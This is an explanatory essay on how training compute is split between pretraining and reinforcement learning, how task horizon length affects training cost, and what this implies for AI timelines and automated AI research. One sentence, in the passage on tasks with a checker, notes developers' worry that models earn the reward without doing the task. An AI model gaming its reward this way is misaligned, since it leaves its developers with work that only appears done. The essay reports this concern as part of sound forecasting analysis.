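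Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on text that was mostly code. To test whether this helps RL, it gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each copy through a short supervised stage and an identical RL run. Copies with lower loss on Cursor's own code before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

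Three versions of one model are not enough to fit a scaling law, and Cursor didn't report whether using the same compute for more RL would have helped more. Still, Cursor had a commercial reason to divide its compute well, and it chose to do more pretraining even though the base model had already seen a lot of code.

The content of the pretraining text can matter as much as the amount. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often one kind of story, such as problems about a school, appeared in pretraining. When it made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL didn't carry the model's arithmetic skills over to that kind of story. When it made up 1%, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations. They also found that combining mid-training with RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using the same total compute for RL alone. Some of the compute a developer sets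 aside for RL may therefore be better used for training on text that resembles the RL tasks.

### Why rare rewards favour earlier stages

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question with equations instead of language models. In its model, pretraining is a one-layer network that learns which parts of the data carry useful information. A second simple network then uses this information to make T yes-or-no decisions in a row. In supervised fine-tuning, the second network receives an answer for every decision, although some answers are wrong. In RL, it earns a reward only if all T decisions are right.

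If each decision is right with probability P, independently of the others, an attempt earns a reward with probability

P^T

Before any fine-tuning, the network is guessing, so P is 50%. With 12 decisions, it earns a reward once in 4,096 attempts. If fine-tuning first raises P to 80%, it earns one in about 15 attempts, or 281 times as often. The network learns only from rewarded attempts, so without fine-tuning, it barely improves during a long first stretch of RL, even though it is using compute. Once P begins to rise, rewards become more frequent and progress speeds up.

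Supervised fine-tuning avoids most of the plateau because it gives feedback on every decision. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, on school mathematics problems. Without supervised fine-tuning, the model's reward stayed near zero for the first part of RL. Copies that had some supervised fine-tuning before RL improved sooner.

Rewarding partly correct attempts also shortens the plateau. If 5 correct decisions in a series of 10 are enough for a reward, accuracy at first improves 126 times as fast as when all 10 must be right. But later the network still gets rewards for attempts that contain mistakes, so its last errors disappear much more slowly. It makes sense to start with partial credit and then require complete solutions, which is how Sun and colleagues got their model past its plateau on the Manufactoria puzzles.

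### Why the best RL share can fall again

Patel and colleagues calculated the best division of compute among all three stages. Pretraining received the largest share. In a case with six decisions and wrong answers for 20% of the supervised examples, the best share for RL rose and then fell as the total budget grew.

This differs from the chess result, probably because of supervised fine-tuning. In the equations, longer supervised fine-tuning shortens the plateau and raises the accuracy RL eventually reaches. When pretraining was held fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget shifted the best split towards the supervised stage. In the chess experiments, every model had the same supervised training, so compute was divided only between pretraining and RL.

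These equations also give the supervised stage an unrealistic advantage by treating its answers as free. For real models, someone has to write the answers or pay for a stronger model to generate them. The equations also assume that a supervised attempt takes the same compute as an RL attempt, though for real models an RL token takes more compute than a supervised one. In the calculation, a higher rate of wrong answers moved compute from supervised fine-tuning to RL. The best RL share may therefore keep rising for work that experts can check but can't demonstrate cheaply, such as a large software project with good tests.

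Pretraining gets the most compute in this model partly because it limits how low the error can go after fine-tuning. This minimum error is proportional to one over the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it takes four times as much pretraining data. More RL can't lower it, because the later stages can't recover information that pretraining discarded. Real fine-tuning can change the whole network, so the limit is probably less strict for language models. The equations also leave out an agent's ability to correct its mistakes.

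### What applies to frontier models

The relationship between pretraining and RL is likely to carry over. Lower pretraining loss led to better RL results in chess, mathematics and programming, in models with 20 million to 30 billion parameters. A frontier developer should therefore not treat RL as a replacement for pretraining, even when RL is growing faster. Given the chess results and the exchange rates above, RL's share of compute in early reasoning models, about 1%, was probably too low.

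The exact percentages are much less likely to apply. The largest budget in the chess extrapolation was 10^21 FLOP, and Xiaomi used thousands of times as much to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Chess also has a small vocabulary and answers that can be checked perfectly, and it requires no general knowledge.

Two other differences suggest that pretraining deserves a larger share in language than in chess:

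- **Chess models run out of gains from data sooner.** Ten times more games removed about 79% of the part of the loss that was due to limited data. The corresponding figure for language, from the estimate that Shen and colleagues cite, is about 48%.
- **A chess score counts only chess.** It leaves out the many other abilities that a general-purpose model gains from pretraining.

However, the chess models had plenty of games to learn from. A developer that has already used most of the good text in its field would gain less from further pretraining, so the best share of compute to devote to RL would be higher.

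RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or money, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. The chess shares are in FLOP. If returns are roughly logarithmic, the best division of spending doesn't depend on the price of each operation, because a higher price proportionally reduces the number of operations bought. If an RL operation cost three times as much as a pretraining one, a 28% share for RL would still be 28% of the money, but only about 11% of the FLOP. Xiaomi's main RL run for Pro accounted for an estimated 17% of the two stages' combined cost, which is not far below the chess range, but under 1% of their FLOP.

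Two developers who spend the same share of compute on RL could also get quite different results, depending on how they divide it within RL. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) kept the RL budget roughly constant and varied the division between generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. For a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards from simple rules, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a separate model scored the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because the scoring used compute. The best division also changed with model size and with the test used to judge the result.

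Developers can estimate the best share for their own models without relying on chess. They can take two checkpoints from different points in pretraining, give each a short and a long RL run, and use the results to roughly estimate a and b. The runs have to be long enough to get past any initial plateau, or they will make RL look less useful than it is.

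## Do longer tasks need proportionally more training?

Learning longer tasks probably takes more training, but nobody has shown that the amount grows in proportion to their length. In a toy experiment from 2023, the number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, so at first it grew more slowly than the horizon. Small language models that practised on short chains of problems also got better at slightly longer ones. Neither experiment involved work that lasts for weeks. If success on such work is rare enough, the training required could grow much faster than the length of the task.

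### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, brought this question into AI forecasting with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report used the human brain to estimate how large a TAI model would have to be, then estimated how much compute it would take to train. It gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. At least two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, used the same method, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes.

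For a model built like today's neural networks, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each sample. Cotra's central estimates were about 10^16 for F and 3 × 10^14 for P.

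H is the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In next-token prediction, the model gets feedback almost immediately, from the next token. If a model could learn only from the final result of a month-long project, one sample would take a month.

H multiplies everything else in the formula, so a model that needed a month of experience per sample (167 working hours, or about 600,000 seconds) would take about 600,000 times as much compute as one that needed a second. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called H the biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, the median estimate ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. Even the lower figure is over a million times the compute Xiaomi used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

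The effective horizon can be much shorter or longer than the task. According to the report's definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, rare or noisy rewards lengthen it, as do unusual situations that matter a lot. Frequent feedback shortens it. Cotra's example is a model that answers customer service calls. A cautious estimate of its horizon would be the length of a call, a few minutes, but Cotra expected it to be much shorter. Much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English, where the horizon is close to one token, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

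Cotra nevertheless took long horizons seriously, because a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection developed in humans over generations lasting many years, and short tasks might not teach them.

### How many long attempts would it take?

The usual reply is that models can learn most of what they need in pretraining, leaving comparatively little to learn from long tasks. If so, assuming that every sample is as long as the longest task would greatly overstate the compute required.

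*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, suggests dividing training into phases and giving each its own horizon. For example, suppose pretraining takes 10^13 samples of one second each, and each subjective second takes the same compute in both phases. The table shows how many long attempts would take as much compute as this pretraining, and how much compute 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made, would add.

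| Length of each attempt | Attempts that would match pretraining | Compute added by 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2.8 billion | 0.2% |
| One 40-hour week | 69 million | 8% |
| One 167-hour month | 17 million | 32% |
| One 2,000-hour year | 1.4 million | 380% |

Month-long tasks add about a third to the compute if a few million attempts are enough, but multiply it by 600,000 if the model needs 10^13 attempts. The number of long attempts therefore matters far more than the length of each one. The real additions would be larger, because the example leaves out the extra arithmetic and idle chips that RL involves compared with pretraining.

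Long attempts also slow training. Cotra expected that a long-horizon model would have to run at thousands of forward passes per second, because training would otherwise take too long. A model working at 100 times human speed would need 1.7 hours for a task that takes a person 167 hours. If each training step had to wait for such an attempt, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take about two years, however many chips ran attempts in parallel. Overlapping the steps would shorten this, but the model would then learn partly from attempts by older versions of itself.

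### The transfer calculation

In early 2021, a new scaling law offered a way to estimate how many long samples pretraining could replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, and others had first learned from ordinary text. The researchers worked out how much additional code a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the pretraining. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

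D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of code. This multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, and the formula implies that it becomes about 290 times smaller when the set is 1,000 times larger. The formula applies only when the fine-tuning set is at most 10% of the amount of code that would bring the model within 1% of its best possible loss. With plenty of code, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch.

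Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, applied the law to Cotra's model in a forum comment. He assumed that a transformative model has 3 × 10^14 parameters and needs 10^13 samples, and that a sample of a long task takes 10^7 times as much compute as a sample of a short one. Training the model from scratch on long tasks would then take 10^7 times as much compute as training it on short ones.

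Shah then considered a model c times larger. It needs c^0.8 times as much pretraining data and takes c times as many operations per sample, so pretraining takes c^1.8 units. In return, more of its knowledge transfers to the long task. To get the equivalent of 10^13 long samples almost entirely from transfer, the law requires

long samples = 7.74 × 10^17 × c^(−2.1)

Dividing by 10^13 and multiplying by 10^7 turns this into units of compute:

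total = c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^(−2.1)

The total is lowest when c is 1,163, at about 600,000 units. Pretraining would then reduce the multiplier from 10 million to 600,000, a factor of 16. Shah had already expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude, so the result hardly changed Shah's timelines.

### The cost of a larger model

The calculation appears to leave out a factor of c. A model 1,163 times larger takes 1,163 times as many operations for each long sample too, but the long-task part of the formula uses the original model's cost. A participant in *how do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, a forum discussion from April 2021 in which Shah returned to the calculation, points out that fine-tuning still takes the usual 6 operations per parameter for each data point. With the missing factor, the formula becomes

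total = c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^(−1.1)

The best enlarged model is now about 10,600 times the original size, and the total is 4.65 × 10^7 units.

| Calculation | Relative model size | Long samples | Pretraining compute | Long-task compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long samples only, from scratch | 1 | 10^13 | None | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| Shah's original | 1,163 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 3.3 × 10^5 | 2.8 × 10^5 | 6.1 × 10^5 |
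| Same size, with the missing factor | 1,163 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 3.3 × 10^5 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 3.3 × 10^8 |
| Best enlarged size, with the missing factor | 10,600 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 1.76 × 10^7 | 2.89 × 10^7 | 4.65 × 10^7 |

Training the enlarged model takes almost five times as much compute as training the original from scratch, so the saving in compute disappears. But the enlarged model needs about 3,700 times fewer long samples than a model without pretraining, compared with 35 times fewer in Shah's version. A developer with plenty of chips but few long tasks might accept that exchange, although the enlarged model would still need 2.7 billion long samples, about 500 times the number of attempts R1-Zero made.

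These numbers are weak evidence either way, because small changes in the assumptions change them greatly. For example, the law measures data in characters, so Shah's calculation in effect treats one sample of a long task as one character of Python. If a sample counted as four characters, about the length of a token, even the uncorrected formula would give a total of 1.1 × 10^7, and there would be no saving.

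More relevant pretraining has the opposite effect on the result. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, which raised the constant in the law from 19,000 to 210,000 and lowered the exponent on D_F from 0.18 to 0.096. With those values and the missing factor, the best enlarged model takes 3.9 × 10^6 units, 2.5 times less than training from scratch. The calculation may also be too strict, because Shah required the equivalent of 10^13 samples at every model size, and a larger model usually needs less data to reach a given performance.

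The law is the weakest part. It fitted models that spanned about four orders of magnitude in size, and the corrected calculation applies it to a model with 3 × 10^18 parameters. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and only in next-token prediction, and they say it's unclear whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning. There may also be a limit to what pretraining can supply, however much of it is done. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) calls this limit the transfer gap, and it determines how efficient fine-tuning would be after unlimited pretraining. If the gap between text and month-long projects is wide, larger models won't keep reducing the number of long attempts needed in the way the formula implies.

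### A fixed part and a part that grows

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the effect of the horizon directly. They trained small networks to label handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At each step, the network saw a random digit, chose a label and immediately received a reward of 1 or 0.

The researchers changed only how far ahead the algorithm looked when it judged a label. With a horizon of 1, each label got credit for its own reward. With a horizon of 256, it also got credit for many of the rewards that followed, although it had no effect on them because the digits were independent. Those later rewards were noise, and averaging out noise takes more samples. In theory, the noise in each update has one part that belongs to the task and another that grows roughly in proportion to the horizon h. The number of samples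 needed for a given accuracy should therefore be

samples = a + b × h

The number of samples the networks needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this formula closely, though less well for short horizons and larger networks.

Suppose a is 100 times b. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only doubles the number of samples, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by about nine, which is almost proportional. Cotra's formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for long horizons, but for shorter ones it exaggerates how many more samples a longer task needs. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever get long enough for the fixed part, a, to become negligible.

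Hilton and colleagues also found that, to use compute efficiently, a model had to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 than a model of the same size did on the digits with a horizon of 1. The difference in horizon is a plausible reason, but the game is harder in other ways too. These models were all trained from scratch, and the researchers estimate that even an infinitely large one would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice at Dota 2 as a person. They expect pretraining to narrow that gap.

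The digit experiment leaves out the problem of rare rewards. Its networks got a reward or a failure at every step, so they never had to search for a first success. Hilton has cautioned that accounting for both a long horizon and rare rewards could raise the estimate of the compute required.

Rare rewards can make the training needed grow much faster than task length, because errors compound. If the model in the earlier example gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, going from 10 steps to 50 makes the task five times longer but takes almost 70 times as many attempts per success.

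One response is to lengthen tasks only as the model improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) argues that when agents earn a single pass-or-fail reward after many turns, the limit on turns during training should depend on the agent's current competence instead of staying fixed. It cites the findings of Hilton and colleagues in support.

### Training on short chains and succeeding at longer ones

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tasks that gradually became longer. They linked school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model received a reward only if the last answer was right.

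They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct in stages, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 training steps and 200 examples. The table shows accuracy on test chains. The middle column gives accuracy when the longest chains in training were one problem shorter than the test chains.

| Length of test chain | Before RL | After training on chains up to one problem shorter | After training on chains up to five problems |
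|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

The model made about 90% of its improvement on chains of five before it had trained on any chains that long. It also began to succeed often enough to learn from them. A group of 16 attempts has a 44% chance of containing at least one success when the success rate is 3.6%, and a 79% chance when the rate is 9.2%.

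Other ways of using the same problems worked much worse. Training only on single problems helped slightly with chains of two and not at all with longer ones. Training only on chains of five didn't improve performance on long chains, because successes were too rare. Mixing all lengths at random didn't help either, even with the same amount of compute, so the order of training mattered too.

A long task can also be harder than its separate steps suggest. Before RL, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains take additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers. They describe accuracy as the reliability of each step multiplied by a second reliability that depends on the length of the chain. That is a reason to include some long tasks in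 training even when a model is already good at short ones.

This partly conflicts with the experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues described earlier, in which training on single operations was enough to make many chains solvable. Their operations came from invented algebraic systems, so the models had more to learn about each step. The GSM8K model was already good at single problems but weak at connecting them.

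Motwani and colleagues also argue theoretically that the number of samples a model needs can grow exponentially with chain length if it trains only on full-length chains with a pass-or-fail reward. Starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them reduces this to polynomial growth. In their experiment, each stage used the same number of training steps, but the attempts probably got longer. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of problems in the chain, the five stages together generated about 15 times as many tokens as the first stage alone. That is more than the five times as many they would have generated if attempts had stayed the same length, but far fewer than exponential growth would eventually require.

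Training on chains also improved accuracy on harder mathematics, including MATH-500 and the AIME competition, by up to a factor of 2.06, and the model did better on several unrelated kinds of reasoning puzzle. It stayed ahead of models trained in other ways even when each had 128 attempts at a problem. This suggests that RL did more than help the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

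Still, success on chains of five was below 10% after training, and every chain was made of problems a child can do. Going from four problems to five is a much smaller step than going from an hour's work to a month's. A real project can't always be split into pieces that a program can check, and a mistake made in the first week may not be noticeable until the last week.

Results from commercial models are more impressive but harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found that they can complete increasingly long software tasks, but developers don't publish how long the tasks used in RL would take a skilled person. A model can do in an hour what takes a person a day, so it could have practised day-long tasks during RL. Its success on such tasks might come from that practice or from training on shorter ones.

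AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that long tasks should eventually need little extra training. People handle a years-long project by dividing it into smaller goals and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Once a model has learned to plan, remember and organize its work, the same skills should help with projects of almost any length. On this view, going from one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years. The chain experiments fit part of this argument, since the model learned something about connecting steps that helped with longer chains. They don't test whether longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills, and the low accuracy on chains of five suggests that this model was far from that point.

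### What became of the horizon parameter

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had contributed more to the forecast's error than the horizon had. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but data from Epoch AI put the rate at about 200%. Combined with growth in spending and hardware, this increased effective compute 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast.

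The retrospective also concludes that all three horizon ranges were off by at least an order of magnitude. It describes a horizon of seconds as too short, because models can already do tasks that take people hours, and a horizon of years as unnecessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter parts. But the high and low estimates cancelled out. The forecast would barely have changed if it had used only the assumption that AI must match the brain, with a horizon of hours to days.

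This judgment mixes two quantities. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's parameter is the amount of experience in one training sample. A model could learn almost entirely from next-token prediction, with a horizon of about a second, and still complete tasks that take a day. The success of such models is therefore a reason to think the effective horizon was short, and doesn't rule out a horizon of seconds. A lot of RL on long tasks would weaken that conclusion, because it would raise the average horizon.

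The horizon still matters, however. The medians for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 13 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 7. The horizon had a small effect on the final forecast because Cotra spread the probability over many values. Anyone confident in a single long horizon would have made a large error.

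Marius Hobbhahn's *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed the horizon weights only modestly. It gives Cotra's weights for short, medium and long horizons as 20%, 30% and 15%, with the rest on other hypotheses, and Hobbhahn's best guess as 24%, 35% and 17%. Hobbhahn made a larger change to algorithmic progress, assuming a doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of 2 to 3.5. The forecast was later found to have gone wrong on algorithmic progress.

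*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is more sceptical about using the horizon in forecasts at all. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company can take months or years to give it, which suggests that their horizons differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. But someone who learns to run a company also learns from meetings, sales calls and monthly accounts. Nobody knows how to divide such work into these shorter lessons, or how much of the skill each one provides. The paper therefore recommends keeping a wide range of horizons in forecasts and perhaps giving more weight to the short ones, because developers have often found ways to teach long tasks through short tasks.

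## What does this imply for when capable models and automated research arrive?

RL has probably brought capable AI closer, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the work. Part of the speed came from a one-time increase in RL compute, which started at about 1% of pretraining compute, so developers could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Some forecasters expected progress to slow once this was no longer possible. By November 2026 progress hadn't visibly slowed, but better algorithms and AI's help with research could explain that even if RL's returns are poor.

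People draw three conclusions from RL's low resource needs. Optimists expect models to improve quickly at any task with an automatic checker. Others think RL's growth was a one-time catch-up and must now slow to the growth rate of total compute. Ord also argues that RL's returns are so poor that this slowdown lengthens timelines, the expected time until AI reaches some milestone.

### Tasks with a checker

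Progress sped up where RL is easiest to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked several measures of ability for acceleration and found it on three, mainly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't focused their RL on that set-up.

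RL would produce this pattern, but the comparison is weak. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Models also improved quickly on WeirdML, even though RL hadn't targeted it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of the problems models could solve doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes of human work in June 2023 to about 38 hours in February 2026.

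Having a checker isn't enough to make a task suitable for RL. In the Manufactoria experiments, a perfect checker was useless on puzzles the model never solved, and the developers Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about models that earn the reward without doing the task. The check also has to be cheap, because RL repeats it so many times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took these limits into account in his April 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which forecast very rapid progress on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little original thought. He expected that by the end of the year, models would succeed half the time at such tasks, even ones that would take a person years or decades.

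### How long the reserve could last

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with about ten times as much RL compute. At that rate, RL compute would grow a thousandfold a year, while the total compute of leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow faster than the total only while it is a small part of it. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

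If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining compute stays constant, RL reaches 10% after four months and parity after eight. The table gives the time to parity from other starting points, and for pretraining compute that grows fourfold a year.

| RL at the start, as a share of pretraining | Months to parity, constant pretraining | Months to parity, growing pretraining |
|---|---|---|
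| 0.3% | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 3.8% | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Epoch AI had little information about the starting point. It used an estimate that R1's RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens and taken 20% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's later figures imply that R1-Zero's RL generated tens of billions of tokens and took at most 0.7% as many FLOP as pretraining. Replacing 20% with 0.3% delays parity with pretraining compute by only seven to nine months.

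The leading developers now seem to have used up most of their room to scale RL by shifting compute from other work. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL already take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, so moving the rest to them would increase the compute they get by a factor of only 1.8. Another tenfold increase has to come mainly from more chips, which would take about 20 months at fourfold growth a year, instead of four months.

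The arithmetic behind this inference is sound, but it doesn't show how much progress depended on the growth of RL compute. Epoch AI noted that most of the improvement in reasoning models might have come from better data or algorithms, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. It also gave reasons growth might stop before parity, including a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the parallel experiments needed to find working methods.

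### Ord's case for longer timelines

Ord's October 2025 essay estimates that RL needs a million times more compute to produce an improvement the size of a GPT generation. If that is right, scaling up RL can't feasibly provide another such improvement once it already uses as much compute as pretraining. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs used for Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that held them all, and training would use five years of the world's electricity production.

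Ord concluded that timelines should lengthen, because cheap scaling of RL was nearly over and more of the remaining progress would have to come from letting models think longer. In later replies to critics, Ord narrowed this to the claim that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before. Ord still expected progress to slow, but treated this as a separate question that also depended on whether AI would speed up its own development.

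One critic replied that RL would let models do longer and more valuable tasks, so users would pay for the extra thinking. Ord doubted that most would. Many consumers pay less than a dollar a day for AI, and Ord thought developers could expect no more than about ten dollars from most people in the near future. Some businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times more per query, but Ord was sceptical of that too.

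Expensive inference may delay the wide use of an ability much more than its use in AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these amounts overstate its costs. But the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best agents for three months.

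### What METR measured

A slowdown should show up in METR's time horizons. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using more long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated them again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

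| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend for 2019 to 2025, published in March 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Trend since 2023, published in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Trend since 2024, published in January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Trend published in November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable part of compute spending. In November the trend was still tenfold a year. That counts against a slowdown in 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

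The latest horizons are less clear evidence than the trend. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Those two numbers alone would imply a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than 3.6 months but faster than the old trend. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra considered this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 27-hour figure is close to the original forecast. It is also far below the years or decades that Greenblatt expected, though that prediction covers only a selected kind of software task.

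However, comparing horizons measured on different sets of tasks is risky. METR's January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The safest reading is that progress hasn't fallen back to the pace of 2019 to 2025. It is harder to tell whether progress is a little faster or slower than in 2025.

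### Fast progress without faster compute growth

METR's trend doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Between 2024 and 2026, developers also improved pretraining, gave models more inference compute and found better algorithms. Any of these could have offset weaker gains from RL.

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It also saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but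 had little confidence in this finding. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If METR is right, progress could speed up even if Ord's exchange rate is accurate. The exchange rate describes how much a given method gains from more RL compute, but AI can also help researchers find better methods. So the weak step in the third inference is going from poor returns on compute to slower progress overall.

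The assessment is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that its index of progress may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This only partly conflicts with METR's account, since METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but spending also covers experiments and staff.

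*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect compute to matter more in the long run. In its model, compute is used both to train better models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, slowing compute growth to twofold a year would raise the doubling time to 7.2 months. The horizon would then take about 19 months, instead of 9.5, to grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

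Progress in proportion to compute fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, but that was before AI did much of the research. If AI agents can design more informative experiments or find algorithms with fewer experiments, progress could outpace compute. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has begun, but agents still need chips to test their ideas, as the model illustrates.

### Which parts of AI research can a program check?

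AI research includes tasks with quick automatic checks, such as fixing a bug or making a program run faster. Other tasks have clear results that take weeks to arrive, such as developing a new pretraining method that must be tested in a large run. For choosing a research direction, researchers may never agree on the right reward. RL should speed up the tasks with quick checks most, but OpenAI's internal results don't fit this pattern neatly. The table combines a breakdown from OpenAI's report with one reported in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

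| Work at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents do worst at writing code that serves a model to users, even though engineers can check that code comparatively easily by testing its outputs and measuring its speed. They do much better at communication, which has no automatic checker but plenty of examples in pretraining text. A checker makes a task suitable for RL, but the task's difficulty and how well pretraining has prepared the model for it apparently matter at least as much. TechRadar also lists software quality and planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses, and tests don't measure either very well.

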